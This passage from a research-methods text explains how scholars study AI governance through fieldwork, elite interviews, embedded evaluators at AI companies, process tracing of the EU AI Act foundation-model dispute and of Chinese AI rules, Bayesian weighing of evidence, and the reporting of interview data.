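Observation has produced clearer findings in laboratories, where the researcher can stay for months. The sociologist Florian Jaton did fieldwork in an academic image-processing laboratory, learning to program while he followed a group that was designing an algorithm to detect the parts of a picture that attract people's attention. In a 2017 article and a 2021 book, *The Constitution of Algorithms*, he describes how the group first had to build a reference database by choosing images and collecting human judgements about what stood out in them. The database defined the problem that the algorithm solved, and the group also used it to measure how well the algorithm worked.

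Jaton watched the scientists decide what problem their database was meant to solve. In the group's published paper, the database would appear as a tool for a problem that already existed. An interviewer would have struggled to learn about these choices, because once the work is finished they seem obvious to the people who made them.

A university group with no product to protect can admit a sociologist fairly easily. A frontier lab is harder to enter because it has trade secrets, security rules and lawyers, and the obvious ways round them have drawbacks. A researcher who takes a job there signs the same confidentiality agreement as everyone else, and one who comes as a guest sees what the host arranges. The two doctoral students in the security operations centre probably got in because they were willing to work shifts, but AI companies need less help with their entry-level work.

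In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues study the AI safety community through its online forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Much of this activity is public online, so researchers need little permission to study it. Public material works well for studying how a community recruits and what it rewards, but less well for studying disagreements that members keep off the forums. People who post publicly under their own names have also not necessarily agreed to be in a study.

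### When the researcher helps write the rules

Many people who study AI rules also help to make them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, chaired a working group on the code of practice, and academics sit on standards committees. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which was running a project on the policy process at the time, describes its staff monitoring the Geneva debate and sharing their findings with states in bilateral meetings on the same visit. If a delegate had then repeated one of those findings in the hall, the researchers could have recorded their own influence as a national position.

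Participants also have a stake in how the process is described. They have reason to think a standard mattered if they spent two years on it, and to blame the process if their proposals were rejected. A researcher who hopes to be invited to the next committee may soften the account, as interviewers do with sources they need again.

Draft texts raise a separate problem because committees circulate them in confidence so that members can suggest things they may later withdraw. A researcher who quotes an abandoned draft makes it harder for members to do this next time. The researcher may be able to wait until the final text is public and then ask the committee to release the earlier versions. If it refuses, the researcher can describe the kind of change made without quoting the drafts, but readers can't check the description.

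Consent is hard to get when researchers take part in the meetings they study. People at a standards meeting think they are speaking to a fellow expert, and they may be dismayed to find themselves in a journal article. Collecting signed forms from 300 attendees is impractical. A researcher who plans from the start to publish can ask the chair to announce it, repeat the announcement in the working group, and leave out anyone who objects. One who decides to publish afterwards should treat the meetings as background and ask participants for interviews about them. Some researchers write only about their own part in events, which methodologists call auto-ethnography, but it is hard to describe an argument without describing what the other side said.

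Defenders of taking part reply that only participants learn how such bodies make decisions, and they are partly right. Reasons for a wording often come up only in a small drafting group, and members may not remember them a month later. Equinet's representative would have had much less to reflect on if she had applied only to observe. But participants learn mostly about their own corner of the process, and may be less able than an outsider to see what everyone in the room takes for granted. Much of what they learn is confidential, so it improves their judgement but gives readers no evidence.

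An insider is probably most useful as one member of a research team. The insider keeps a dated log of their own proposals, and a colleague who never attended the meetings analyses the clauses those proposals affected. The paper should at least disclose the insider's role, and a list of the clauses they drafted is much more useful than a statement that they "took part in the process".

### Embedded evaluators

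In September 2026, AI companies began promising inside access that sounds like fieldwork. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would offer similar access. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers then signed a letter asking that such evaluators be "meaningfully independent" and have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

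Anthropic went first, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, six METR staff have desks, company hardware and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The METR staff can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Other evaluators get less access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers, and evaluators on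 the lowest need approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The terms are tighter. Transluce's pilot was to begin in early December and last six weeks. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, can request redactions, and bars Transluce from publishing results on models used only inside OpenAI. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

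The reaction was mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases the company approves the team and can choose which staff the team meets. OpenAI responded, in an NPR story reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that there are no standards yet for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

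Unlike fieldworkers, embedded evaluators check whether a company's claims about its models are true, and they get evidence that ethnographers are unlikely to see. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI's evaluators may see source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This access can lead evaluators to disagree with the company. After reading a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published these conclusions in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), although Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

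A fieldworker studying how people inside a company reach decisions would learn much of it from casual conversation. OpenAI restricts this in its terms for Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), under which six people will work inside the company for four months. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can prove it independently. The NPR story reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which gives employees worried about their jobs a reason not to approach.

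An evaluation is based on an agreement between two organisations, the evaluator and the developer, whereas a university ethics board would expect each interviewee to give their own consent and be free to withdraw. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. If companies agree, its evaluators will be conducting elite interviews with better access than any academic has had, and will need to settle with each engineer whether the employer can learn what they said.

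## How process tracing uses interviews to explain a decision

A researcher who has interviewed the negotiators, or sat in the room with them, still has to show why they decided as they did. In process tracing, the researcher compares rival explanations by listing the steps each one implies and looking for the evidence those steps would have left, including interviewees' accounts.

In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) suggests starting with a narrative or timeline, and warns that the analysis fails if the researcher hasn't adequately described each step. For example, a researcher can't test the claim that "lobbying weakened the AI Act" without specifying which text became weaker, and when.

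### The dispute over foundation models

In autumn 2023 the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. They had not yet agreed how to regulate foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses. The Parliament and Spain, which then held the Council's presidency, favoured stricter duties for the most powerful models. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, these duties included trying to break a model's safeguards before release and auditing it afterwards. France, Germany and Italy then objected.

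Published accounts disagree about the day of the deadlock. *AI Act at risk* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, describes a 9 November meeting of the Telecommunications Working Group, a technical committee of the Council. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended that meeting two hours early. Verfassungsblog puts the deadlock on 10 November. The Parliament's staff don't normally attend Council working groups, so Taylor Wessing may have merged two meetings.

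An interview helps establish the order of events. The following Wednesday, Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, spoke on the record for *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He recalled leaving the room "last Friday", which was 10 November. The three governments probably objected among the member states on Thursday, and the Parliament's team walked out on Friday. The order matters because an email a company sent on Thursday evening could not have caused Thursday's objection.

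The three governments also wrote a joint paper. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*, they wanted the law to focus on AI systems and their uses instead of the models. They proposed that companies regulate themselves under a mandatory code of conduct and publish information sheets about their models. The governments got only part of this. The deal reached in December imposed binding duties on all developers of general-purpose models, and stricter ones on developers of the most powerful models, but it relaxed many of the earlier proposals.

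The governments' position and the final compromise therefore need separate explanations, and the rest of this case covers the governments' position. Taylor Wessing attributes it to pressure from national AI companies, the best known being Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France. The rival explanation is that the governments wanted European competitors to the American companies as a matter of industrial policy, and would have resisted strict rules whatever their national companies said.

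The steps in the two explanations would have left different traces:

| Step | If lobbying changed the position | If industrial policy produced it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the companies made contact | Officials accept rules on models, or have no firm view | Officials already oppose such rules | Earlier instructions to negotiators |
| Contact with companies | It comes before the change | It may come at any time, perhaps at the ministry's request | Diaries, emails, lobbying records |
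| The objection | It uses arguments new to the ministry | It uses arguments from existing national strategies | Dated drafts of the position |
| Discussion among colleagues | Officials mention what the company needs | Officials mention national strategy | Interviews with several ministries |

The most widely reported evidence does little to show which explanation is right. IAPP reports that France and Germany argued that companies such as Mistral would suffer. A government would make this argument whether Mistral had persuaded it or it had already wanted a national AI champion.

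### The four tests

Collier uses four tests that other political scientists had developed. He sorts them by whether failing a test rules out an explanation and whether passing it is enough to confirm the explanation.

A **straw in the wind** is evidence that is neither necessary nor sufficient to confirm an explanation. For example, Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, lobbied for Mistral. His connections make it a little more plausible that the lobbying worked, but former ministers also lobby without success.

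Failing a **hoop test** rules out an explanation, but passing doesn't confirm it. Mistral was founded in April 2023, so if a researcher found that France had already instructed its negotiators in 2022 to resist rules on foundation models, the company could not have been the origin of that position. If the 2022 instructions contained no such order, Mistral's lobbying would remain a possible cause, but so would a change in the government's industrial policy in 2023.

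A **smoking gun** is evidence that is enough to confirm an explanation, but the explanation can still be true without it. An example would be an email in which a French official tells a colleague to oppose the rules because Mistral has asked. Not finding such an email would prove little, since the request could have come by phone.

A **doubly decisive** test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Suppose a ministry kept a complete file with the reason for every change to its instructions. If the recorded reason was a company's request, that would confirm lobbying as the explanation. If the position came from a strategy written before any company made contact, that would rule lobbying out. Even then, the researcher would have to trust that officials had recorded their real reasons. Collier notes that single tests this strong are rare in social science, though several weaker ones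 together may achieve the same result.

The same clue can belong to different categories, depending on how unusual it is. Collier illustrates this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dead horse trainer is found with a surgical knife. If carrying such a knife is extremely unusual, it is a smoking gun for the theory that he meant to harm the horse, but if it is only somewhat unusual, it is a straw in the wind. Similarly, a phrase from a company's position paper that appears in a government draft is strong evidence of the company's influence if nobody else used the phrase, and weak evidence if many others in Brussels did.

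In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (2017), Tasha Fairfield and the physicist Andrew Charman argue that the four categories are unnecessary, because evidence can have any degree of strength. They cite a published example of a smoking gun that was 20% probable if the explanation was true and 5% probable if it was false, so finding it would only multiply the explanation's odds by four. Fairfield, whose interview with a Chilean opposition deputy appeared earlier, had used the four tests in her published work on taxing elites. In an appendix, she and Charman replace those tests with explicit probabilities, comparing her explanation with three rivals on six pieces of evidence.

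### Putting numbers on the evidence

Their method uses Bayes' rule, which says how much new evidence should change someone's confidence in an explanation. With two rival explanations, the simplest version uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds compare the two explanations before the researcher considers the evidence, and posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. If *L* is lobbying, *I* is industrial policy and *E* is the evidence, the rule is:

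P(*L* given *E*) / P(*I* given *E*) = [P(*L*) / P(*I*)] × [P(*E* given *L*) / P(*E* given *I*)]

Fairfield and Charman insist on comparing an explanation with a specific rival, not just with the possibility that it is false. Suppose, in their example, that police find a suspect's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other possible killer is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other possible killer is the suspect's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it. Similarly, a French paper that defends Mistral looks suspicious if the alternative is a government with no interest in AI companies, but not if the alternative is a government trying to build one up.

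The rival explanations must also be mutually exclusive. Lobbying and industrial policy are not, because a ministry that wants a national champion will listen when such a company lobbies it. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier recommends work by Sherry Zaks on rival explanations that can be true together. Fairfield and Charman would divide such a pair into several exclusive options, from "almost entirely lobbying" to "almost entirely industrial policy". A simpler solution is to define each explanation by what would have happened without the lobbying. "Lobbying" then means that the three governments would have accepted the stricter rules if the companies had not approached them, and "industrial policy" means that they would have objected anyway.

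Suppose a researcher initially considers these two explanations equally likely, so the odds are 1:1. The probabilities that follow are invented to show the arithmetic.

An official who took part in the negotiations tells the researcher that lobbying decided the matter. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the fact that the official said this as the evidence, and asking how probable it is under each explanation. The probability might be 0.5 if lobbying did decide the matter. It might still be 0.25 if lobbying didn't, because negotiators who lose an argument often blame lobbyists. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so even odds become 2:1.

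A think-tank researcher then says the same thing. When the interviewer asks how she knows, she mentions a newspaper story that the official had also cited. Someone who has read the story will probably repeat it whether or not it is true, so the probability of her saying this might be 0.8 under either explanation. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the odds stay at 2:1. An interviewer who mistook her for an independent witness would multiply the odds by 2 again and get 4:1.

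Finally, the researcher obtains a dated draft of the government's position that contains distinctive wording from a paper the company had sent the government shortly before. The probability of finding such a draft might be 0.3 if lobbying changed the position and 0.03 if it didn't.

| Evidence | Probability if lobbying | Probability if industrial policy | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
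| Official blames lobbying | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 2:1 |
| Think-tank researcher repeats the press story | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 2:1 |
| Draft contains the company's wording | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 20:1 |

Odds of 20:1 correspond to a probability of about 95%. The draft accounts for most of the shift in the odds, even though the researcher had only a 30% chance of finding such a draft if lobbying was the cause. Evidence can be improbable under both explanations and still be strong if it is much less probable under one of them.

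Who says something can matter more than how many people say it. It would be embarrassing for a French official to admit that Mistral had changed the government's mind. If the chance of hearing that admission were 0.1 under the lobbying explanation and 0.01 under the industrial policy explanation, the likelihood ratio would be 10, the same as for the draft. A lobbyist who claimed credit for the change would add very little, because lobbyists have to impress their clients. If the chances were 0.6 and 0.5, the ratio would be 1.2.

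### When two witnesses are one source

Think-tank researchers who repeat press reports are a problem in interviews about AI policy. For example, two experts separately told Wei and colleagues about Cédric O's lobbying for Mistral, but both may have read about it in the news, possibly in the same article. Wei and colleagues use the case as an example of officials moving into industry, and don't claim that it explains the final text of the AI Act. Citing the two experts as confirmation that Mistral's lobbying changed the Act would go further than the study does.

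Even two people who have never spoken to each other may not be independent witnesses. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an interview in December 2005 and a news story from the previous May that contain the same claim. The interview can't have influenced the story, but the interviewee may have read the story. The researcher should ask how probable the story is given both the explanation and the interview. This probability can differ between explanations, so two sources can be dependent under one explanation and independent under another.

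It helps to separate what an interviewee could have read from what they add. If one of Wei and colleagues' experts had also named an official whom O had met, and the press had not reported the meeting, that detail should get its own likelihood ratio.

Written accounts of the dispute raise the same difficulty. Taylor Wessing and Verfassungsblog both write that the three governments acted "under pressure from" AI companies. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) write in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that Germany and France wanted to spare their domestic AI companies some regulation, but they say they drew the article from an analysis on their firm's website. The firm is probably Taylor Wessing, in which case two of the three accounts share a source. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* quotes Amnesty International's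 secretary general urging the governments not to give in to the technology industry's claims. A campaigner would make this appeal whether or not the industry had caused the governments' objection, so the quotation is almost no evidence that it had.

Academic accounts based on documents emphasise different causes. Some scholars compare legislative drafts, lobbying records, corporate position papers and press reports, and conclude that smaller local companies played a pivotal role. Others use legislation, national strategies and public statements to trace France's approach to its centralised state and its desire for strategic autonomy. The two views may be compatible, since a state that wants strategic autonomy will value a local AI company. The explanations differ most over the three governments' instructions, but published process-tracing studies that include interviews with the officials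 who wrote them are hard to find.

A researcher who could interview only a few people might start with diplomats from the Spanish presidency, because they were talking to all sides, and ask when each government first objected to rules on foundation models. If France had objected quietly for months, the "sudden U-turn" that Taylor Wessing describes was only when outsiders noticed. Companies' lobbying could still have caused the objection, but the researcher would need to look for lobbying that took place before France first objected.

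Zenner spoke while the talks were still going on, and said that on the Friday he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing. He might have remembered better odds a year later, when it was in force. But he worked for the Parliament, so he is a better source on the walkout than on why France objected.

### Tracing Chinese rules without the officials

Chinese officials are even harder to interview than French ones, so Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment starts from the published rules. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he breaks a regulation into its terms and requirements and traces each one back through state media, academic debate and the bureaucracy, an approach he calls "reverse engineering". In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), he applies it to China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see online,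 and its 2022 rules on AI-generated content.

Some of the evidence comes from dated texts. Sheehan found few mentions of "algorithmic recommendation" in state media before late 2016. Then the Communist Party's newspapers began attacking Toutiao, a popular news app whose algorithm chose stories to suit each reader. In September 2017 the website of the *People's Daily* ran three critical articles in three days. This timing is good evidence that the party's concern about who controls the news came first, because the party uses these outlets to signal its priorities. The outlets are a much poorer source on disagreements inside the government.

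Published drafts can also serve as a hoop test. The final rules on algorithms ban their use for unfair competition, and Sheehan thinks the market regulator, which enforces competition law, most likely asked for this. If so, the ban should be missing from the August 2021 draft, which the internet regulator issued alone, and present in the December version, which the market regulator also signed. The ban does appear only in the December version, but the public could comment on the draft in between, so a suggestion from outside the government would have produced the same change.

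Sheehan used interviews to explain why the rules protect delivery workers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an exposé of how delivery apps' algorithms pushed drivers to run red lights, and it caused a public outcry. Advisers who took part in drafting the rules told Sheehan that the article and the outcry prompted these provisions. The advisers are well placed to know, and the order of events fits their account.

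Their account leaves some steps uncertain. In July 2021, a month before the draft, the State Council (China's cabinet) called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms, and later that month seven agencies issued guidance to protect food delivery workers. The drafters may have responded directly to the outcry or copied a policy that others had already adopted in response to it. Sheehan is also unclear about when the clause was added. He discusses it among the additions made between the draft and the final version, but later writes that the August draft already included such protections. Both versions are public, so this is easy to check.

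Sheehan does not say how many advisers he spoke to, when, or what part each had in the drafting. He writes that regulators may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, and that some give only general comments while others write parts of the text. An adviser who wrote the clause would be a much better informant than one who attended a workshop. Scholars who advise the government may also like the idea that research and public opinion shape the law. Sheehan may have had to leave out these details to protect his sources, but a rough count and a description of their roles would probably have been safe.

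The history of the term "deep synthesis" shows the limits of documents. Chinese officials had been planning to regulate "deepfakes". In May 2020 the research institute of the technology company Tencent published a report proposing "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name for AI-generated content. According to Sheehan, the term had never appeared in Chinese state media before then. In January 2022 the internet regulator used it in the title of its draft rules.

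The regulator is very unlikely to have invented the same term independently, so this is close to a smoking gun for where the word came from. But Sheehan says Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for the term, or it may have spread through policy discussions until the drafters picked it up. The public documents would look the same in both cases, and he calls the route "a mystery". He is more confident in his summary, where he writes that technology companies successfully nudged regulators towards the term. A drafter who remembered where they first heard it could largely settle the question.

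The change of wording may not have helped Tencent. Regulators adopted the company's broad definition along with its term, so the rules cover AI-generated text and image enhancement as well as face-swapping. A company's wording in a law is therefore stronger evidence that the company had influence than that it got what it wanted.

Sheehan also uses the lack of traces as evidence that President Xi Jinping and other top leaders were not the key players in shaping these rules. The many changes that lower-level actors made support this. But a quiet instruction from the top is the kind of event least likely to show up in public documents or advisers' recollections. If the chance of finding no sign of an instruction were 70% when one had been given and 95% when none had, finding no sign would raise the odds that none was given by only about a third.

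### Invented probabilities

One objection to the Bayesian method is that researchers make up the numbers. For example, nobody has measured how often officials falsely blame lobbyists. Fairfield and Charman accept that the figures involve "a substantial dose of arbitrariness" and recommend checking how much the conclusion depends on them.

In the worked case, someone who initially thought industrial policy four times as likely as lobbying would end at 5:1 in favour of lobbying, or 83%, instead of 95%. A more sceptical reader might think the official would have blamed lobbyists anyway, so the statement adds nothing, and that the shared wording is only three times as likely under lobbying. From even odds, this reader would end at 3:1, or 75%. All three estimates favour lobbying, but the 95% figure holds only under the original assumptions.

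Fairfield and Charman also suggest using a logarithmic scale, because it makes large differences in strength easier for people to judge. They measure the weight of evidence in decibels, as 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and suggest treating about 30 decibels, or odds of 1,000:1, as decisive. The worked case reaches only 13 decibels, so its 95% falls some way short of decisive.

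The usual defence of Bayesian analysis is that researchers already make these judgements without writing them down. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, passes on a remark by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys that Bayesian analysis makes transparent "the judgments we had to be making anyway". This seems right, and writing the judgements down also shows where researchers disagree. If two researchers differ mainly over how often a company's wording turns up in government papers by chance, they can count how often it appears in other government papers.

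Critics have also questioned whether the benefits justify the effort. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, respond with a more positive view of the method. For most interview studies, a sensible compromise is to leave out the final percentage and explain why each of the two or three most important pieces of evidence would be more surprising under the rival explanation. Readers can then judge the reasoning even if they distrust the figures.

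### Explanations fitted afterwards

A researcher who already knows the outcome can nearly always build a story that leads to it. Fairfield and Charman respond that the order in which a researcher considers the evidence doesn't affect the mathematics. Anyone who thinks of a new explanation halfway through must assign new prior odds and reassess all the evidence. This would keep an ideal reasoner from making the error, but people tend to find evidence less surprising once they have an explanation for it.

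Searching documents for any match makes this worse. In the worked case, the chance of a match between the company's wording and the draft was 3% if lobbying had made no difference, which is reasonable for a phrase the researcher chose in advance. But suppose the company's paper contains 20 distinctive phrases, each with a 3% chance of appearing in the draft by coincidence, and the researcher looks for any of them. If the coincidences are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%. Even if lobbying would produce a match 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls from 10 to about 2, and the final odds from 20:1 to 4:1.

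Researchers can avoid fitting an explanation to the evidence by writing down, before they open the files, which phrases, dates and meetings each explanation predicts. A colleague who doesn't know which explanation the researcher prefers could also estimate the likelihood ratios. It also helps to ask interviewees about predictions the researcher hasn't yet checked. If the lobbying explanation implies a meeting in October 2023, an official's diary entry for that month is a fairer test than rereading the draft that suggested the explanation.

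Sheehan's approach has a related weakness because it begins with the final text, where a proposal that officials considered and dropped may leave no trace. Tracing the worker protections back to a magazine article shows one route from public anger to law, but not how many other articles caused just as much anger and changed nothing. Interviewers could fill part of this gap by asking drafters what they left out.

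### What one case can say about others

Even a complete explanation of the French position in November 2023 would not show how often companies change governments' minds, but it could refute a claim that something always or never happens. The two regulations Sheehan studied are enough to reject the idea that all of China's AI rules are edicts from the top, if his account is right. They can't show that the next regulation will develop the same way.

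Researchers can learn more from a single case by comparing its parts. Commentators on the European dispute single out French and German companies, yet Italy took the same position as France and Germany. If pressure from a national AI company moved governments, Italy's position still has to be explained, perhaps by an Italian company that the press overlooked or by a wish to side with Paris and Berlin. An interview with an Italian negotiator might therefore be more useful than a third one in Paris.

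To learn how often lobbying works, researchers also need cases in which companies lobbied and lost. The AI Act negotiations may contain one. France, Germany and Italy asked for self-regulation, but the December deal included binding duties. Researchers could test the same explanation against this less favourable outcome by tracing who resisted the three governments' proposal and why the governments settled for less than they had asked for.

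## How interview findings are reported as evidence about developers and governments

Most people who rely on an interview study never read it in full. An official may see its main finding as one sentence in a think tank's summary or a news story, long after the interviews took place. How much the official can rely on that sentence depends on what the researchers published about their interviews and whether the people who repeated the finding kept its qualifications.

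### The interview methods appendix

Survey researchers usually report how many people they asked and how many answered. The political scientists Erik Bleich and Robert Pekkanen think interviewers should do the same in an interview methods appendix, which they proposed in the book chapter *How to Report Interview Data* (2013). In a later summary, Bleich and Pekkanen (2015) argue that interviews suffer from a "credibility gap" because readers know too little about how researchers conducted them, even when the researchers are honest.

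The appendix consists of a short text and a table. In the text, researchers explain how they drew up the list of people to approach, how many accepted, how consistent the answers were and how confident they are in the results. The table has eight columns and a row for each person they sought, including those who refused. Here are the columns, with entries for an imagined engineer at a frontier lab:

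| Column | What it records | Imagined entry |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewee | The person's name or role | Engineer who tested a model before its release |
| Status | How and when the interview took place, or that the person refused or never replied | Interviewed by video call, March 2026 |
| Source | Whether the person was on the original list or came through a referral | Referral |
| Saturation | Whether interviews with this category of people had stopped producing anything new | No |
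| Format | Structured, semi-structured or unstructured | Semi-structured |
| Length | How long the interview lasted | 50 minutes |
| Recording | Audio, or notes and when the interviewer completed them | Notes during the call, completed within an hour |
| Transcript | Whether readers can see it, and if not, why | Confidentiality required |

Bleich and Pekkanen's own example, an imagined study of how the German state dealt with far-right parties, gives the exact day of each interview and often names the person who made a referral. That much detail would be risky in a study of a lab. The employer could look up who was busy on that day, and if it identified one interviewee, the referral would lead it to the next. My imagined entries therefore give only a month and the word "referral". The researcher could still state in the text how many separate referral chains the study used.

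The table's most useful rows are those for people who were approached but not interviewed. In the German example, nobody from the far-right parties gave an interview. Two politicians never replied, a third accepted and then changed their mind, and a party lawyer declined. Two constitutional court judges also never replied. Yet the last row rates overall saturation as "high", because the mainstream politicians, civil servants and anti-racism campaigners gave consistent accounts. A reader who has the table can see that this rating leaves out the people the policy targeted. A study of a lab's safety policy could go wrong in the same way if only the lab's critics agreed to talk.

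Bleich and Pekkanen's table has no column for how each interviewee knew what they reported. They do ask researchers who rely on one or two people to explain why they trust those sources, for instance because a person spoke against their own interests. Many accounts in AI governance are second-hand, so a ninth column with entries such as "took part in the decision" or "heard about it from a colleague" would be worth the extra space.

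They also want researchers to replace vague phrases like "most lobbyists felt" with two percentages, the share of all interviewees who expressed the view and the share among only those who answered a question about it or raised it themselves. The two can differ a good deal, as they did in Field and colleagues' results on whether labs would keep their best systems to themselves.

### What political scientists leave out

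Tuncel checked how much of this information researchers publish. She read 145 articles using elite interviews that appeared in 13 leading political science journals between 2000 and 2023. All were peer-reviewed, so they should be among the better-documented interview studies.

Thirty-seven of the articles (26%) don't give the number of interviews, even in their supplementary materials. In the rest, the number ranges from two to 513. About 71% don't discuss how the researchers recruited people, and 82% have no list of interviewees, even by occupation. Around 88% don't explain why the researchers did or didn't name their interviewees. Only about 10% print the questions, and nearly all of those came out in 2018 or later.

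Leaving out the interview questions may do the most harm. Wei and colleagues published theirs, so readers can tell that people in the 15 interviews that mentioned agenda-setting had already seen it on a list. Nine out of ten of the articles Tuncel read did not include the questions, so readers couldn't check for this.

About 30% of the articles have an appendix on their interviews, and those articles are significantly more likely to list interviewees and to report on consent, ethics review and anonymity. Tuncel takes this as a reason to encourage appendices, and it probably is, since journals limit the length of articles and an appendix gives authors room for the details. But careful researchers may also be more likely to write an appendix, so requiring one from everybody might improve reporting less than the comparison suggests. Nine of the 13 journals had rules about appendices in November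 2024, but only three gave specific guidance on qualitative data.

Her figures exclude books, which have more room to describe methods. She also coded the articles by hand herself, so there is no measure of how often a second coder would have agreed with her. That matters little for checking whether an article gives a number of interviews, but more for judging whether it "openly discusses" a decision about anonymity.

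Tuncel proposes that every study relying on elite interviews should report at least the reasons for its sample size and recruitment method, the structure and mode of the interviews, the consent procedure and ethics review, and the steps taken to protect confidentiality. Her list omits refusals, although she writes in the same article that the people a researcher couldn't interview are often as important as those who talked.

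Nobody seems to have done a similar audit of AI governance reports. Reporting could well be worse in this field, because much of its work comes from think tanks, consultancies and companies, whose reports don't always go through peer review. The interview studies by Field and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues would meet most of Tuncel's minimum, since both give the number of interviews, their length and how the team found people. Sheehan's work on Chinese regulation would not, because it doesn't say how many advisers he spoke to.

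### Ethics review

Only 17% of the articles in Tuncel's review give details of ethics board approval or exemption, and 17% report that interviewees gave informed consent. She notes that elite interviews are often exempt from formal review, which partly explains the low figures.

In the United States, the main federal regulation on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, requires an institutional review board to check many kinds of research before they start. An interview study is exempt if the researchers record the answers in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone, or if disclosure of the answers couldn't reasonably expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation. A study whose answers are both identifiable and potentially harmful can also be exempt, but the board must carry out a limited review of how the researchers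 protect the answers.

An official who explains a published policy will usually fit the second condition, but a lab engineer who describes skipped safety tests won't, because disclosure could end their career. A recording of the engineer's voice would also identify them, so the study would need the limited review, or the interviewer would have to take notes without names. Exemption therefore depends on what people are likely to say, and isn't automatic for "elite" interviewees. An older version of the rule had a separate exemption for interviews with elected or appointed officials and candidates for office, which may be why some researchers still think elite interviews are automatically exempt.

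The rule doesn't cover some interviews, because it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge and excludes journalism. A consultancy that interviews lab staff to write recommendations for a client could argue that it isn't doing research, though the staff face the same risk as they would in a research interview.

Universities have review boards, but most think tanks are too small to need one. RAND has its own, the Human Subjects Protection Committee, which approved the study by Wei and colleagues. The Urban Institute, a Washington social policy think tank, also has one. Others can pay a commercial board or work with a university partner.

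Ethics approval is a sign that somebody outside the team reviewed the plan for consent and data storage, but it doesn't make the findings more accurate. Tuncel calls it a baseline because fieldwork raises problems that the forms don't cover.

### Two hundred conversations and a headline

In late 2022, the US State Department commissioned a study of the risks from advanced AI from Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on the subject. The resulting action plan made far-reaching proposals, including a new federal agency with the power to license AI development. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) write in *Defense in Depth* that conversations with "over two hundred stakeholders" informed the plan.

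The executive summary lists these people as officials from the American, British and Canadian governments, major cloud providers, AI safety organisations, experts in security and computing, and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier labs. It doesn't give the size of any group. There might have been 20 lab staff or 100, and most of the others may have had no first-hand knowledge of a lab's safety practices.

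Journalists described the same conversations in different ways. VentureBeat stayed close to the original wording, reporting "conversations with more than 200 people". TIME wrote of "more than 200 experts". GZERO Media introduced *Avoiding extinction*, its interview with Gladstone's chief executive Jeremie Harris, by saying the company had interviewed more than 200 people "about what risks keep them up at night". Together, these descriptions are likely to make readers picture 200 AI specialists answering the same question, which is much closer to a survey than anything the executive summary claims.

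The headline of TIME's article, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), ends with "Report Says" on the page, but TIME's link-preview version omits those words. Perrigo is careful to explain that the authors shared excerpts of what lab employees had told them privately, without naming the employees or the specific company each worked for.

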